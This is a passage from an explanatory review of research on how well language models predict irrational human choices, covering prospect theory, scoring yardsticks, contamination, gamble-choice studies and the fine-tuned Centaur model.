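# How well language models predict irrational human decisions

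## Irrational decisions and how predictions of them are scored

Large language models are computer programs that learn from very large amounts of text to predict which words come next. Researchers now also use them to predict what people will do, such as whether a shopper will buy at a given price, how a voter will answer a survey, or whether someone will take a bet. They usually give the model a description of a situation, and often of a person, and record its answer. They do this mainly to save money and time, since simulated participants answer almost at once and don't need to be recruited. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) surveys this growing literature and finds little agreement on how to show that such answers are valid.

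People are hard to predict partly because they do not choose the way standard rational choice theory recommends. But their departures from it follow patterns, and a forecaster who knows these patterns can do better than one who assumes that everybody maximises their winnings. How well language models predict irrational decisions depends a good deal on what counts as irrational and how the predictions are scored.

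An irrational decision here means a systematic departure from a stated standard. This excludes random slips, which go in one direction as often as the other and which no forecaster could predict.

### The standard

The simplest standard is expected value, the average payoff of an option with each outcome weighted by its probability. Take a coin toss that pays $150 on heads and loses $100 on tails. Its expected value is 0.5 × $150 − 0.5 × $100 = $25. Someone who played it many times would gain about $25 per toss, so by this standard a person should accept the bet.

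But money is a crude measure of what people care about. Daniel Bernoulli argued in 1738 that an extra coin matters less to a rich person than to a poor one, so the two can reasonably disagree about what the same lottery ticket is worth. Expected utility theory therefore replaces the payoff with its utility, a number for how strongly the person prefers that outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives the example of a walker deciding whether to carry an umbrella when the chance of rain is 60 per cent. The walker assigns a utility of 5 to staying dry with an umbrella, 0 to getting wet, and 10 to staying dry without one. Taking the umbrella gives 5 for certain. Leaving it gives an expected utility of 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker should take it.

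Why should anyone's preferences fit such a formula? John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that they will, for some set of utilities, provided they obey four axioms:

- Completeness: given any two options, the person prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the person's ranking, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B.
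- Independence: mixing the same third prospect into both options, at the same odds, does not change which one the person prefers.

The most famous violations are of independence. In *Advances in Prospect Theory*, Tversky and Kahneman (1992) offered 156 money managers bets on the next day's move in the Dow Jones index. One option guaranteed $25,000. The other paid $25,000 if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, nothing if it rose by 30 to 35, and $75,000 if it rose by more. The guaranteed payment was chosen by 68 per cent. Tversky and Kahneman then changed both options to pay nothing if the index fell or rose by less than 30 points, and 77 per cent chose the riskier one. Both options had lost the same payment, so the change should have made no difference. But 53 per cent of the managers switched from the safer option to the riskier one, and no assignment of utilities to sums of money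 is consistent with that pair of choices.

Refusing the coin toss is a weaker example of irrationality. It departs from maximizing expected value, but someone for whom $100 is a lot of money could refuse and still satisfy all four axioms. A claim that someone chose irrationally is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the standard being used.

### Prospect theory

Prospect theory is the best-known attempt to describe what people do instead. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published it in 1979 and revised it in 1992. In this theory, people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point, usually their present position, rather than by their total wealth. They give losses more weight than gains of the same size. They also give small probabilities too much weight and moderate or large ones too little.

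Two functions carry all this. The value function turns an amount of money x into a subjective value:

`v(x) = x^α for gains;  v(x) = −λ × (−x)^α for losses`

An exponent α below 1 makes each further dollar count for less. The loss-aversion parameter λ is the number by which losses are multiplied. The weighting function turns a stated probability p into a decision weight:

`w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)`

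Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters by having 25 graduate students at Berkeley and Stanford choose repeatedly between gambles and sure amounts over three one-hour sessions. The median estimates were 0.88 for α, 2.25 for λ, and 0.61 for γ with gains and 0.69 with losses. At a γ of 0.61, a 5 per cent chance of winning gets a weight of about 13 per cent, and a 95 per cent chance gets about 79 per cent.

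The students' prices show the resulting pattern. They valued a 5 per cent chance of winning $100 at $14, well above its expected value of $5, and a 95 per cent chance at $78, well below its expected value of $95. Their attitude to risk reversed for losses. They treated a 5 per cent chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $8, so they would pay more than the expected loss to avoid the risk, as people do when they buy insurance. They treated a 95 per cent chance of losing $100 as equivalent to a sure loss of $84, so they would rather gamble than pay $90 to avoid it.

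Now the coin toss again, with the median parameters:

- The $150 win has a value of 150^0.88, about 82.2.
- The $100 loss has a value of −2.25 × 100^0.88, about −129.5.
- The 50 per cent chance gets a weight of 0.421 for the gain and 0.454 for the loss.
- The total is 0.421 × 82.2 − 0.454 × 129.5, or about −24.

The total is negative, so the theory predicts that people will refuse a bet worth +$25 on average. The −24 is in units of subjective value, not dollars, and a sure loss of roughly $15 would feel as bad. The students' own answers agree with this prediction, since the median student wanted a possible win of $202 before accepting an even chance of losing $100. Under the fitted formula, the win would have to be about $274, so prospect theory is an approximation even for the people it was fitted to.

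The prediction depends heavily on λ, and researchers disagree about its value. Brown, Imai and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-analysis of Empirical Estimates of Loss Aversion*, pooled 607 estimates from 150 articles and found a mean of 1.955, which still predicts that people will refuse the coin toss. With the other parameters held fixed, the prediction changes to acceptance once λ falls below about 1.32. Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, cite two analyses with estimates below that threshold. A meta-analysis of 17 studies put λ at 1.31, and a re-analysis of Brown and colleagues' data put it at 1.07 for gambles with gains and losses of equal size.

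Who is choosing also matters a lot. Chapman, Snowberg and colleagues (2024), in *Looming Large or Seeming Small?*, offered a representative sample of 1,000 Americans an even chance of winning $10 or losing $12, a bet with an expected value of −$1. Sixty per cent took it, compared with 28 per cent of 437 undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh. Across their surveys, the researchers classed around half of the US population as loss tolerant, meaning that they give more weight to gains than to losses. These people are also irrational by the standard of expected value, but in the opposite direction from the loss aversion described in textbooks.

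Other well-known patterns can occur without a gamble. In framing, people choose differently when the same options are described differently, for instance as lives saved or as lives lost. In anchoring, an irrelevant number shifts a person's later estimate toward it. The endowment effect is people's tendency to demand more to give up something they own than they would pay to get it.

### Having a bias, acting one out, forecasting one

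Research on language models and irrationality conflates three questions that need different tests: whether a model's own choices are biased, whether it can imitate a biased person, and whether it can predict what real people will do.

Researchers test for a model's own bias by offering it the gambles and recording its choices. *Sparks of Rationality* (Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues, 2026) did this with Qwen-3-4B, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, with step-by-step reasoning switched on. The model switched sharply from the sure amount to the gamble once the gamble's expected value was higher, and it showed little loss aversion. On such tasks it is a good deal more rational than the median Berkeley graduate student, but these results don't show whether it could predict that student's choices.

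Human experts can forecast a choice that most of them would not make themselves. Chapman and colleagues asked 87 experts, mostly economists, about the $10/$12 bet. Only 10 per cent would have accepted it, but on average they forecast that 31 per cent of students would, close to the true 28. Their forecast for the general public was much less accurate, at 30 per cent when the true figure was 60.

Language models imitating people can show bias in more situations than people do. In *Predicting Biased Human Decision-Making with Large Language Models in Conversational Settings*, Pilli and Nallur (2026) used a chatbot to give 1,648 people classic decision problems after either a simple or a mentally taxing chat. Three of the six problems tested framing, and three tested status quo bias, the preference for whichever option is described as the current arrangement. Language models then simulated the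 participants. People showed a reliable bias in six of the twelve combinations of problem and chat. The simulated participants showed a reliable bias in eleven of the twelve when the models were instructed to be highly susceptible to bias and lean towards irrational judgments, and in nine when the instruction was neutral.

The simulations got the size of the bias wrong as well as its frequency. In a problem about whether to leave one teaching job for another, describing a job as the current one shifted people's choices by 0.46 on a standard measure of the difference between two proportions, which cannot exceed 3.14. Under the neutral instruction, the simulated shift was 2.78, and nearly every simulated professor stayed in the current job. The simulation got the direction of the bias right but was useless as a forecast.

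### Ways of getting a prediction

The most direct method is to ask the model for a forecast, such as what share of people will accept a particular bet. The model answers with percentages for the whole population, which researchers call a verbalised distribution.

In persona prompting, the researcher tells the model to answer as a person with a given description, such as a 25-year-old woman in full-time work in Britain, repeats this for many descriptions, and counts the answers. Model-generated answers used in place of a survey of the public are called synthetic respondents. A digital twin is a model prompted with detailed data about one real person, such as an interview or past survey answers. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) reviews the known weaknesses of personas: models do not keep to them consistently, especially when the persona has unusual preferences,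 and tend to fall back on stereotypes.

A third method uses the probabilities that a model computes for "A" and "B" before it writes an answer. A researcher with access to these probabilities can treat them as the predicted split, but they are often inaccurate. *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) repeats an earlier finding that they are usually much more concentrated on a few answers than real opinion is. *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) uses a simpler check, a coin with a known bias. The model's probability for heads should match the coin's, but it is far off. Models can describe a distribution more accurately than they can sample from it, which the paper calls the knowledge-to-simulation gap.

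Finally, fine-tuning changes the model itself by training it further on chosen data, here records of human choices. It also changes which way of asking works best. *BehaviorBench* (2026) compares ways of asking on nine tasks, scoring each by how much probability one would have to shift, and how far, to turn the predicted distribution into the human one. Most general-purpose models did better when they stated the distribution than when researchers sampled answers one by one. Centaur, a model fine-tuned on psychology experiments, ranked second among all the models when sampled but last when asked to state the distribution. It seems to have learned to answer like a participant but not to describe how a group of participants would answer. A poor score can therefore result from the way of asking as much as from the model.

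### Yardsticks

Correlation measures whether predictions rise and fall with the real results, but it ignores scale. If three interventions change behaviour by 1, 2 and 3 percentage points and a model predicts 3, 6 and 9, the correlation is a perfect 1.0 even though every forecast is three times too large. Such forecasts may be good enough for picking the best intervention, but not for deciding whether any of them is worth its cost.

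The exaggeration shows up in the average error. For survey answers, researchers often convert this error into individual-level accuracy by dividing the average gap between predicted and real answers by the range of the answer scale, then subtracting the result from one. On a scale from 1 to 7, a prediction of 5 for someone who answered 4 is off by one step out of six and scores 83 per cent. Most people answer near the middle of most scales, so even crude predictions get high scores, and a model can score high when its predictions have no correlation with the differences between people.

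Predictions that are right on average can still have the wrong distribution. Hullman and colleagues list several studies in which simulated answers varied less than those of real people, a fault known as under-dispersion. They also describe a simulation by Egami and colleagues in which machine-made labels were right 90 per cent of the time. When these labels replaced human ones in a statistical analysis, the estimate was off by roughly 30 per cent, and the stated 95 per cent confidence intervals contained the true value only about 40 per cent of the time. This can happen whenever the errors are correlated with what is being studied, for instance when a model slightly overrates the generosity of one political party and underrates that of the other.

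Even a perfect forecaster would not score 100 per cent, because people answer the same question differently at different times. When Tversky and Kahneman repeated six of their gambles in later sessions, the correlation between a student's earlier and later prices averaged only 0.55. Test-retest accuracy, which measures how closely people reproduce their own earlier answers, therefore serves as a practical upper limit. If people repeat 80 per cent of their answers two weeks later and a model matches 68 per cent of the original answers, researchers divide 68 by 80 and report 85 per cent. This is reasonable, but readers can easily mistake the result for the share of answers the model matched, when it is a share of the attainable score.

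The floor for a model's score deserves at least as much attention. Simple baselines set it, including a coin flip, the most common answer, the expected-value rule, prospect theory and a panel of human forecasters. Pilli and Nallur's results for individual choices show why these baselines matter. Given each participant's demographic details and chat transcript, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 predicted 72 per cent of choices correctly in a problem about dividing a budget. It also scored 72 per cent from the text of the problem alone, so the personal information did not improve its accuracy. In an investment problem, the same kind of information raised accuracy from 28 to 76 per cent. In a problem about choosing a restaurant, the model scored 48 per cent, no better than a coin flip. Pilli and Nallur also point out that a model can inflate its accuracy by choosing the biased option every time. If 70 per cent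 of people stick with the status quo, a program that always predicts "stay" is right 70 per cent of the time but identifies none of the people who will leave.

### Contamination

All of these measures are meant to score predictions, but a model may instead be recalling results it saw during training. This exposure to a test's results is called contamination. It can happen because language models train on much of the public internet, which includes famous experiments, their results and decades of commentary.

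Suppose a test covers 100 experiments, of which 60 were in the training data. If the model gets 95 per cent of those right and 60 per cent of the rest, it scores 81 per cent overall. That score overstates the model's accuracy on new experiments, which is 60 per cent. General knowledge of psychology from the training data does not inflate the score in this way, because a model that applies what it has read about loss aversion to an unfamiliar bet is doing what a human expert does.

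Yechiam and Tarabeih show how readily a model reproduces published findings. Without any abstract to read, OpenAI's GPT-4o accepted and rejected gambles as if its λ were 1.09, close to neutral. Its λ was 1.79 after it read the abstract of Brown and colleagues' meta-analysis, which reports strong loss aversion, and 1.04 after it read an abstract reporting almost none. The model was instructed to use only the text provided, so part of the shift comes from following that instruction, and text in a prompt is not the same as text in training data. But in a related experiment without the instruction, the model copied an invented group's choices about as faithfully when the group had 43 members as when it had 10,583, which looks more like repetition than weighing evidence.

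Studies rarely check whether a model has memorised the results it is asked to predict. Hullman and colleagues cite a review of 53 studies comparing models with human participants, only one of which tested models on new scenarios and compared their predictions with human forecasts. The cleanest way to avoid this problem is to test models on experiments run after their training data ends, or to use models whose training data is public, though the second option excludes most of the strongest models. Another way is to define a complete set of scenarios in advance, such as every combination of stakes and number of players in a game, and test the model on a random sample of them. The score then holds for the whole set even if the model has memorised some of it, but not for scenarios outside the set.

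A check for leaked test questions would miss a subtler form of the problem, which is that the published evidence is lopsided. Most evidence on loss aversion comes from laboratories, usually with students. A model that has learned the textbook account would probably forecast that about 30 per cent of people would accept the $10/$12 bet, as Chapman and colleagues' experts did. That forecast would be right for the Pittsburgh undergraduates but thirty points too low for the country as a whole.

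## Choices between gambles

Gambles are a convenient test of whether models can predict irrational choices, because anyone can calculate each option's expected value and compare it with what people chose. *Large Language Models Assume People Are More Rational than We Really Are* (Liu, Geng and colleagues, 2025) is the largest direct test. When models reasoned step by step, they predicted that people would nearly always choose the option with the higher expected value, but people did so much less often.

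### The human data

The human choices come from choices13k, a collection of 13,006 problems that Joshua Peterson and colleagues published in 2021. Each problem is a choice between two gambles. At least 15 people answered each problem, five times each, and the data set records the share of answers that went to each option. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (Zhu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a choice between $27 for certain and a gamble with a 90 per cent chance of $25 and a 10 per cent chance of $92. The gamble's expected value is 0.9 × $25 + 0.1 × $92 = $31.70, so a strict expected-value rule predicts that everyone will take it. People usually split between the options, so a good forecaster has to predict the share of answers each option gets.

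Liu and colleagues used the 9,831 problems in which participants knew the probabilities and saw the results of their choices. They asked models to predict one person's choice, to predict the percentage of people choosing each option, or to choose as if they were participants. Each request had one version that required an immediate answer and another that required the model to think step by step first.

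### How step-by-step reasoning changed the predictions

The table gives the results for predicting one person's choice. The first two columns of figures show the predictions' correlation with what people did, and the last two show their correlation with the expected-value rule. People's real choices correlated at 0.48 with that rule.

| Model | People, immediate answer | People, step by step | Expected value, immediate answer | Expected value, step by step |
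|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.38 | 0.46 | 0.18 | 0.57 |
| Llama 3 70B | 0.53 | 0.62 | 0.34 | 0.80 |
| Claude 3 Opus | not tested | 0.58 | not tested | 0.76 |
| GPT-4-Turbo | 0.60 | 0.64 | 0.41 | 0.93 |
| GPT-4o | 0.48 | 0.61 | 0.28 | 0.94 |

Step-by-step reasoning moved every model's predictions slightly closer to people's actual choices and much closer to the choices that maximize expected value. With it, GPT-4o predicted that people would choose the option with the higher expected value in about 97 per cent of problems. The results were similar when the models made the choices themselves.

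Higher correlations with people did not always come with smaller errors. Liu and colleagues also report the mean squared error, which is the gap between the predicted and real shares, squared and averaged over all problems. Reasoning raised this error from 0.137 to 0.160 for GPT-4-Turbo, and also raised it for both Llama models. The error fell for GPT-4o, from 0.199 to 0.164, but GPT-4o's immediate answers were sampled only once per problem, which made them noisier.

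The errors are large mainly because a model that reasons gives the same answer every time, which amounts to predicting that 100 per cent of people will choose that option. If 60 per cent of people take a gamble, a forecast of 100 per cent has a squared error of 0.16, compared with 0.01 for a forecast of 50 per cent. Asking GPT-4o for percentages reduced its error to 0.128, but they still had a correlation of 0.85 with expected value. For comparison, Zhu and colleagues cite an error of 0.020 on choices13k for a version of prospect theory that Peterson's team fitted to human choices with a neural network.

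Some of this error is easy to correct with human data. In *Predicting Human Choice Between Textually Described Lotteries*, Marantz and Plonsky (2025) collected answers from simulated participants and fitted a regression to convert them into human percentages, which gave an error of 0.017. Their lotteries were described in words, without numbers, so this figure isn't directly comparable with Liu and colleagues' results. But it suggests that a model's answers can contain useful information about people even when the raw percentages are far off.

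Even with reasoning turned off, a model errs differently from people. Liu and colleagues fitted 18 theories of choice to GPT-4-Turbo's immediate answers. The best fit was a mixture in which the model usually used probabilities as stated but sometimes ignored them. Prospect theory's distorted probabilities hardly improved the fit.

### Problems with the comparison

The prompts probably explain some of the excess rationality. They described a person choosing "with the goal of maximizing the amount of dollars received", which is close to an instruction to calculate expected value. They also described a single choice, whereas the real participants chose five times and saw results along the way.

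Another difficulty is that some choices counted as irrational in this comparison may have been sensible under the payment rule. According to the prompts, participants received 10 per cent of their reward as a bonus, and no bonus if the reward was negative. For example, a participant might choose between a sure $10 and an even chance of winning or losing $50. The expected-value rule favours the sure $10, because the gamble has an expected value of zero. But the sure $10 pays a bonus of $1, while the gamble pays an average bonus of $2.50, so someone who cared only about real money should gamble.

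Still, the models could predict less rational choices when the prompt called for them. Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o the decision-maker's sex and age, which made almost no difference to its predictions. When they told it that the decision-maker was a monkey and had it reason step by step, the correlation between its predictions and expected value fell from about 0.97 to 0.87, and the correlation with real human choices rose from about 0.54 to 0.63.

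Liu and colleagues did not collect human forecasts of the same gambles, so nobody knows whether people would have predicted the choices better than the models did. They cite a 2006 study by David Faro and Yuval Rottenstreich in which people also predicted that others would be closer to risk-neutral than they were. People may well make the same kind of mistake as the models, though perhaps a smaller one.

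### Inferring preferences from choices

Liu and colleagues' second experiment reversed the task by showing the model what someone had chosen and asking it to infer what that person liked. It was based on a 2017 study by Alan Jern, Christopher Lucas and Charles Kemp, who asked people to rank 47 observed choices by how strongly each suggested that the chooser liked a particular item. For example, someone who takes a bag with one black candy over a bag with four other candies probably likes black candy a lot, but taking the only bag available is no evidence of what the person likes.

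Psychologists model this inference by assuming that the chooser is roughly rational. An option's total utility U determines how likely the person is to choose it:

`P(option j) = exp(U_j) / sum of exp(U_k) over all options k`

Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each possible preference after seeing the choice. Suppose every other candy has a utility of 1, and black is equally likely to have a utility of 1 or 3. The probability of choosing one black candy over four others is 27 per cent if black is worth 3 and 5 per cent if it is worth 1. After seeing that choice, an observer should raise the probability that black is worth 3 from 50 to 85 per cent. If the rejected bag had held one candy, the probability should rise only to 64 per cent.

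With step-by-step reasoning, GPT-4o's ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human ranking and at 0.95 with the ranking from a rational model of this kind. When the items were electric shocks instead of candies, its correlation with people fell to 0.87.

The match is so close because people also interpret other people's choices as rational, even though they depart from rationality in their own. Jern and colleagues found a correlation of 0.98 between people's inferences about candy and the rational model. It is therefore risky to validate a simulation by asking whether it seems realistic, because a simulated person who is too rational may convince human judges who expect rationality.

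But models sometimes draw unsound conclusions from people's choices. Yechiam and Tarabeih told GPT-4o that people had chosen 28 units of one unfamiliar currency over 26 units of another. In every query, GPT-4o concluded that people preferred the first currency, although the larger amount could explain the choice by itself.

### Tests of newer models

Liu and colleagues ran their preference experiment in April and May 2024, before models trained to reason at length became common. In *SimBench*, the closest later test on the same human data, Hu, Baumann and colleagues (2025) asked 45 models to predict the distribution of human answers in 20 data sets, including choices13k. A score of 100 means a perfect prediction, and 0 means no better than assuming that every answer is equally popular. The best model, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, scored 40.8 overall. The leading models did worse on risky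 choices than on opinion surveys.

Extra reasoning didn't help much there either. Letting Claude 3.7 Sonnet reason lowered its overall score to 39.5, and more reasoning effort raised the score of OpenAI's o4-mini only from 27.8 to 29.0. Hu and colleagues suspect that reasoning makes models deliberate too rationally where people use rules of thumb. These scores average over all kinds of questions, so they don't isolate the effect on gambles.

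Most tests of more recent models measure what the models themselves choose. Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, gave the same gambles to 20 models and 360 people. The choices of the leading reasoning models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, had correlations of 0.86 to 1 with expected value, while those of leading models without reasoning training had correlations below 0.5. The highest correlation between any model's choices and people's was only 0.42, for Claude Haiku 4.5. Comparisons between versions of the same open models suggest that training in mathematical reasoning is the main cause of the difference between the two groups of models. The study used variations on only three pairs of gambles, which seem to have been chosen to bring out human departures from expected value, so the exact correlations may not hold for other gambles.

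The pattern continues in later models. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026), GPT-5.2 took the gamble 99 per cent of the time when its expected value was higher than the sure amount, and 3 per cent of the time when it was lower. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4.3 were nearly as consistent. The older and smaller GPT-4o mini took the gamble 54 per cent of the time when its expected value was lower.

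Other evidence suggests that models choose between gambles much as people do. Payne (2025), in *An analysis of AI Decision under Risk*, found that prospect theory often predicted the choices of models, including reasoning models, and that their willingness to take risks depended heavily on the wording of the scenario. Models may be more likely to calculate when given a plain gamble with stated odds than when given a story. *Developmental trajectories of decision making and affective dynamics in large language models* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 gambled about as often as people, but with less random variation. The similar frequency is limited evidence that GPT-4.1 chooses as people do, since two groups can gamble equally often while accepting different gambles.

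Models can be trained to reason about human choices without defaulting to expected value. Zhu and colleagues rewarded a small model for reasoning that ended in accurate predictions of human choices, and its error on new problems fell to 0.015. Models therefore seem to predict overly rational choices because of how they have learned to reason.

### Preferences and beliefs

In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) found a more complicated pattern. They gave 12 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta classic questions from psychology and classified each answer as rational, human-like or neither. Six questions concerned preferences (what someone wants given the odds), and ten concerned beliefs (how someone judges the odds or learns from evidence).

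One of the preference questions has two parts. In the first, you receive $1,000 and choose between another $500 for certain and a 50% chance of another $1,000. In the second, you receive $2,000 and choose between losing $500 for certain and a 50% chance of losing $1,000. Both parts offer the same choice between ending up with $1,500 for certain and having an equal chance of ending up with $1,000 or $2,000. Most people take the sure amount in the first part and the gamble in the second.

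More advanced and larger models answered the preference questions more like people. Claude 2 gave human-like answers to one of the six, Claude 3 Haiku to three, and the larger Claude 3 Opus to four. Such models also answered the belief questions more rationally. Gemini 1.0 Pro answered two of the ten correctly, Gemini 1.5 Flash five, and the larger Gemini 1.5 Pro all ten. Bini and colleagues conjecture that training on human feedback makes preferences more human-like, while more data and computing power help models find the correct statistical answer.

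The first trend seems to conflict with Ge and colleagues' results, but the two studies tested different kinds of model. Bini and colleagues' models date from 2023 and 2024 and had not had the kind of reasoning training that distinguished Ge's two groups. Bini and colleagues also used famous questions, so a larger model may have repeated the human answer from its training data. Ge and colleagues wrote new gambles to reduce this risk.

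Bini and colleagues asked the models to answer the questions themselves, so the study does not measure how well models predict people's answers. A model that answers all ten belief questions correctly might still be able to predict which mistakes people make on them, and one that gives the majority answer to a preference question may be unable to predict whether the majority was 55 or 95 per cent.

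The results matter more for researchers who use a model's own choices in place of human ones. Many real decisions depend on both preferences and beliefs. An investor may sell because they dislike losses and because they think a recent fall is the start of a trend. A simulated investor with human-like preferences but accurate beliefs would reproduce the first reason but not the second, so it might not sell when a real investor would.

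### Adjusting the bias by prompt

If a model is too rational by default, a researcher can try to prompt it into the right amount of bias. In *Large Language Models as Calibrated Measurement Instruments for Behavioral Parameters*, Yee and Koh (2026) tried this for eight biases with four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. They wrote six investor profiles and estimated the resulting bias from the models' choices. For loss aversion, the models accepted or rejected gambles with an even chance of winning some amount or losing $100.

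The models' baseline loss aversion (λ) was between 1.12 and 1.90, below the human benchmark of 2.25 that Yee and Koh used. A profile that described losses as particularly painful raised it to 3.00. Profiles also changed other biases substantially. Models followed the crowd in up to 90 per cent of their choices, compared with 65 to 75 per cent in human experiments.

The low baseline loss aversion is less informative than it looks, because it came partly from the prompt, which described an analytical investor who decides by expected value. The more serious limitation is that forecasters need human data to know in advance how biased to make the simulated person. Loss aversion varies so much between groups of people that a model tuned to 2.25 would mispredict much of the public.

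### Learning from results

People often face the same kind of gamble repeatedly and learn as they go. *Large Language Models are Near-Optimal Decision-Makers with a Non-Human Learning Behavior* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared five models with 360 people on three tasks, 120 per task. In one, players drew cards from four decks without knowing the payoffs. Two decks paid more at first but less in the long run. All five models scored higher than people, and most came close to strategies designed to be near-optimal.

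Li and colleagues fitted a model of learning to the choices and found that the language models also picked up patterns faster than people and more consistently chose the deck with the highest learned value. In the last ten rounds, people divided their choices about equally between the two good decks, which had the same long-run return, while each language model favoured one of them. Four of the five language models also reacted more strongly to losses than people did. This is the opposite of the low loss aversion in Yee and Koh's gambles, so a model's λ in one task is a poor predictor of its λ in another.

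In a second task, players could see the odds. They bet on whether a coin was hidden in a red or a blue box, out of ten boxes in total. People bet cautiously when the split was six to four and raised their bets as the odds improved. OpenAI's o4-mini and the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 bet around 90 per cent whatever the split, and earned the highest scores. As stand-ins for people, the two models would have missed the main human behaviour, which was adjusting bets to the odds.

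## Models trained on records of human choices

The small model that Zhu and colleagues trained on human data learned only about choices between two gambles. Centaur applies the same idea to psychology experiments in general. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) presents it as able to predict and simulate behaviour in any experiment that researchers can describe in words. It predicts people's next choices better than specialised theories do in nearly every experiment compared. But it is less reliable at simulating a person from scratch, and critics dispute whether it explains anything about how people think.

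### Training Centaur

Binz and colleagues built a data set called Psych-101 from 160 psychology experiments, in which 60,092 people made 10,681,650 choices. The tasks include gambles, memory tests, sorting objects into categories, and "bandit" tasks, in which people choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payouts. The researchers used only experiments that had public data on every trial and that they could turn into text without losing much information.

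Centaur's developers rewrote each experiment by hand. Each document covers one participant's whole session, giving the instructions and then what the person saw, chose and received on each trial. *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) reproduces an example in which people learn which trees grow best in two gardens. On one trial in the North garden, the participant sees a tree rated 4 for its leaves and 1 for its branches. They press J to reject it, get 0 points, and learn that planting it would have earned 50. Double angle brackets mark the choice, J.

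The starting point was Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta with 70 billion parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Binz and colleagues left these unchanged and added a small number of new ones, equal to 0.15 per cent of the original total. Each layer they modified then computes:

`Y = X × W + α × X × L1 × L2`

Here X is the layer's input, Y is its output and W is the original table of parameters. Training adjusts only L1 and L2, two much narrower tables, and α sets how much they contribute to Y. Training therefore took little computation, about five days on a single graphics processor.

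Only the participants' choices counted towards the training score, so Centaur learned to predict what people do in experiments rather than how psychologists describe the experiments. In the garden example, training penalised Centaur for giving J a low probability, but not for failing to predict the description of the tree.

### Accuracy on new people and new tasks

Binz and colleagues measured fit by negative log-likelihood, which depends on the probability p that a model gave to each choice a person made:

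`score = −(sum of ln p over all choices) / (number of choices)`

Lower scores are better. A model scores 0.69 if it gives each of two options a 50 per cent chance, 0.22 if it gives the option the person chose 80 per cent, and 1.61 if it gives that option 20 per cent, so confident mistakes raise the score sharply. A model that predicts the same choice for everyone, as reasoning models tended to do with gambles, would score badly.

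For the main test, the researchers trained Centaur on data from 90 per cent of the participants in each experiment and tested it on data from the rest. They then tested it on tasks increasingly unlike those in Psych-101.

| Test | Centaur | Llama without fine-tuning | Specialised model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants, same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| New cover story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
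| New task structure | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| New domain (logical reasoning) | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

Llama gave the choices that new participants made a typical probability of about 56 per cent, and Centaur gave them 64 per cent. Centaur also beat the specialised models, which included a version of prospect theory, in all but one of the experiments compared.

The test with a new cover story took a learning task from Psych-101, a search for treasure by spaceship, and replaced the spaceship with a magic carpet. The test with a new structure, called Maggie's farm, added a third option to a bandit task. Psych-101 has bandit tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with three. The test in a new domain used logical reasoning questions based on the American law school admission test. Binz and colleagues had kept all logical reasoning out of the training data. The rows can't be compared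 with each other because the number of possible answers differs between tasks.

The specialised models were tested under harder conditions than usual. Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* that researchers normally fit such models to each participant separately. Here, one set of parameters was used for all participants. On Maggie's farm, which has three options, the specialised model used parameters from a task with two, and its score of 0.98 is only a little better than the 1.10 for random guessing.

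Llama is a fairer comparison. It received the same text as Centaur, including each participant's earlier choices, and was trained on the same published psychology as Centaur was before fine-tuning. Prior exposure to the experiments therefore can't easily explain why Centaur did better.

### Simulating a whole session

In all of these tests, Centaur was given the person's actual choices on earlier trials before predicting the next one, which makes prediction much easier. Suppose someone picks one slot machine 53 times, notices that it has stopped paying, and picks another for the remaining 47 trials. A rule that always predicts a repeat of the person's previous choice gets 98 of the 99 later choices right. But if the rule has to produce a whole session from its own previous choices, it picks the first machine on every trial.

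Namazova and colleagues tested Centaur on a task of this kind, in which the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur predicted individual choices better than Llama did. But when it played by itself, it adapted only weakly to the change, and in some runs it never switched. Llama's play was more realistic, but realism was measured against a simple mathematical model of learning, so the test doesn't directly compare Centaur with people.

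A second task did use human data. Players first made four choices as instructed, and then had either one or six free choices. People explore more when they have six, because they have more choices in which to use what they learn. Namazova and colleagues found that Centaur's simulated players did not show this difference. Binz and colleagues had reported that on the same task Centaur explored about as much as people did and earned a similar average reward (54.12, compared with 52.78 for people). Centaur could earn a similar average while exploring at unrealistic times, but the two teams' findings on exploration seem to conflict.

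Centaur did even worse on a card-sorting test that was not in its training data, in which players must work out an unstated rule and notice when it changes. A specialised model was better at predicting and simulating people's choices, and Centaur made far more errors than people when it played by itself.

These failures limit Centaur's use for forecasting. Someone predicting an experiment's result before running it has no earlier choices to give the model, so the model has to simulate the whole session.

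### Does it rely on shortcuts?

Centaur might also predict choices well without using the content of the task. Many people tend to repeat their last choice or alternate between options, and a model could predict their choices from these habits alone. Xie and Zhu (2025), in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, raised this possibility after testing Centaur with little more than the sequence of past choices as input.

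Liu and Ding tested it on four tasks that Centaur predicts especially well. They altered the text in three ways:

- With the instructions removed, Centaur still beat the specialised models on all four tasks.
- With the instructions replaced by an order to answer J every time, it again beat them on all four, although a model that obeyed the order would have done very badly.
- With everything removed except the past choices, it still beat them on two of the four.

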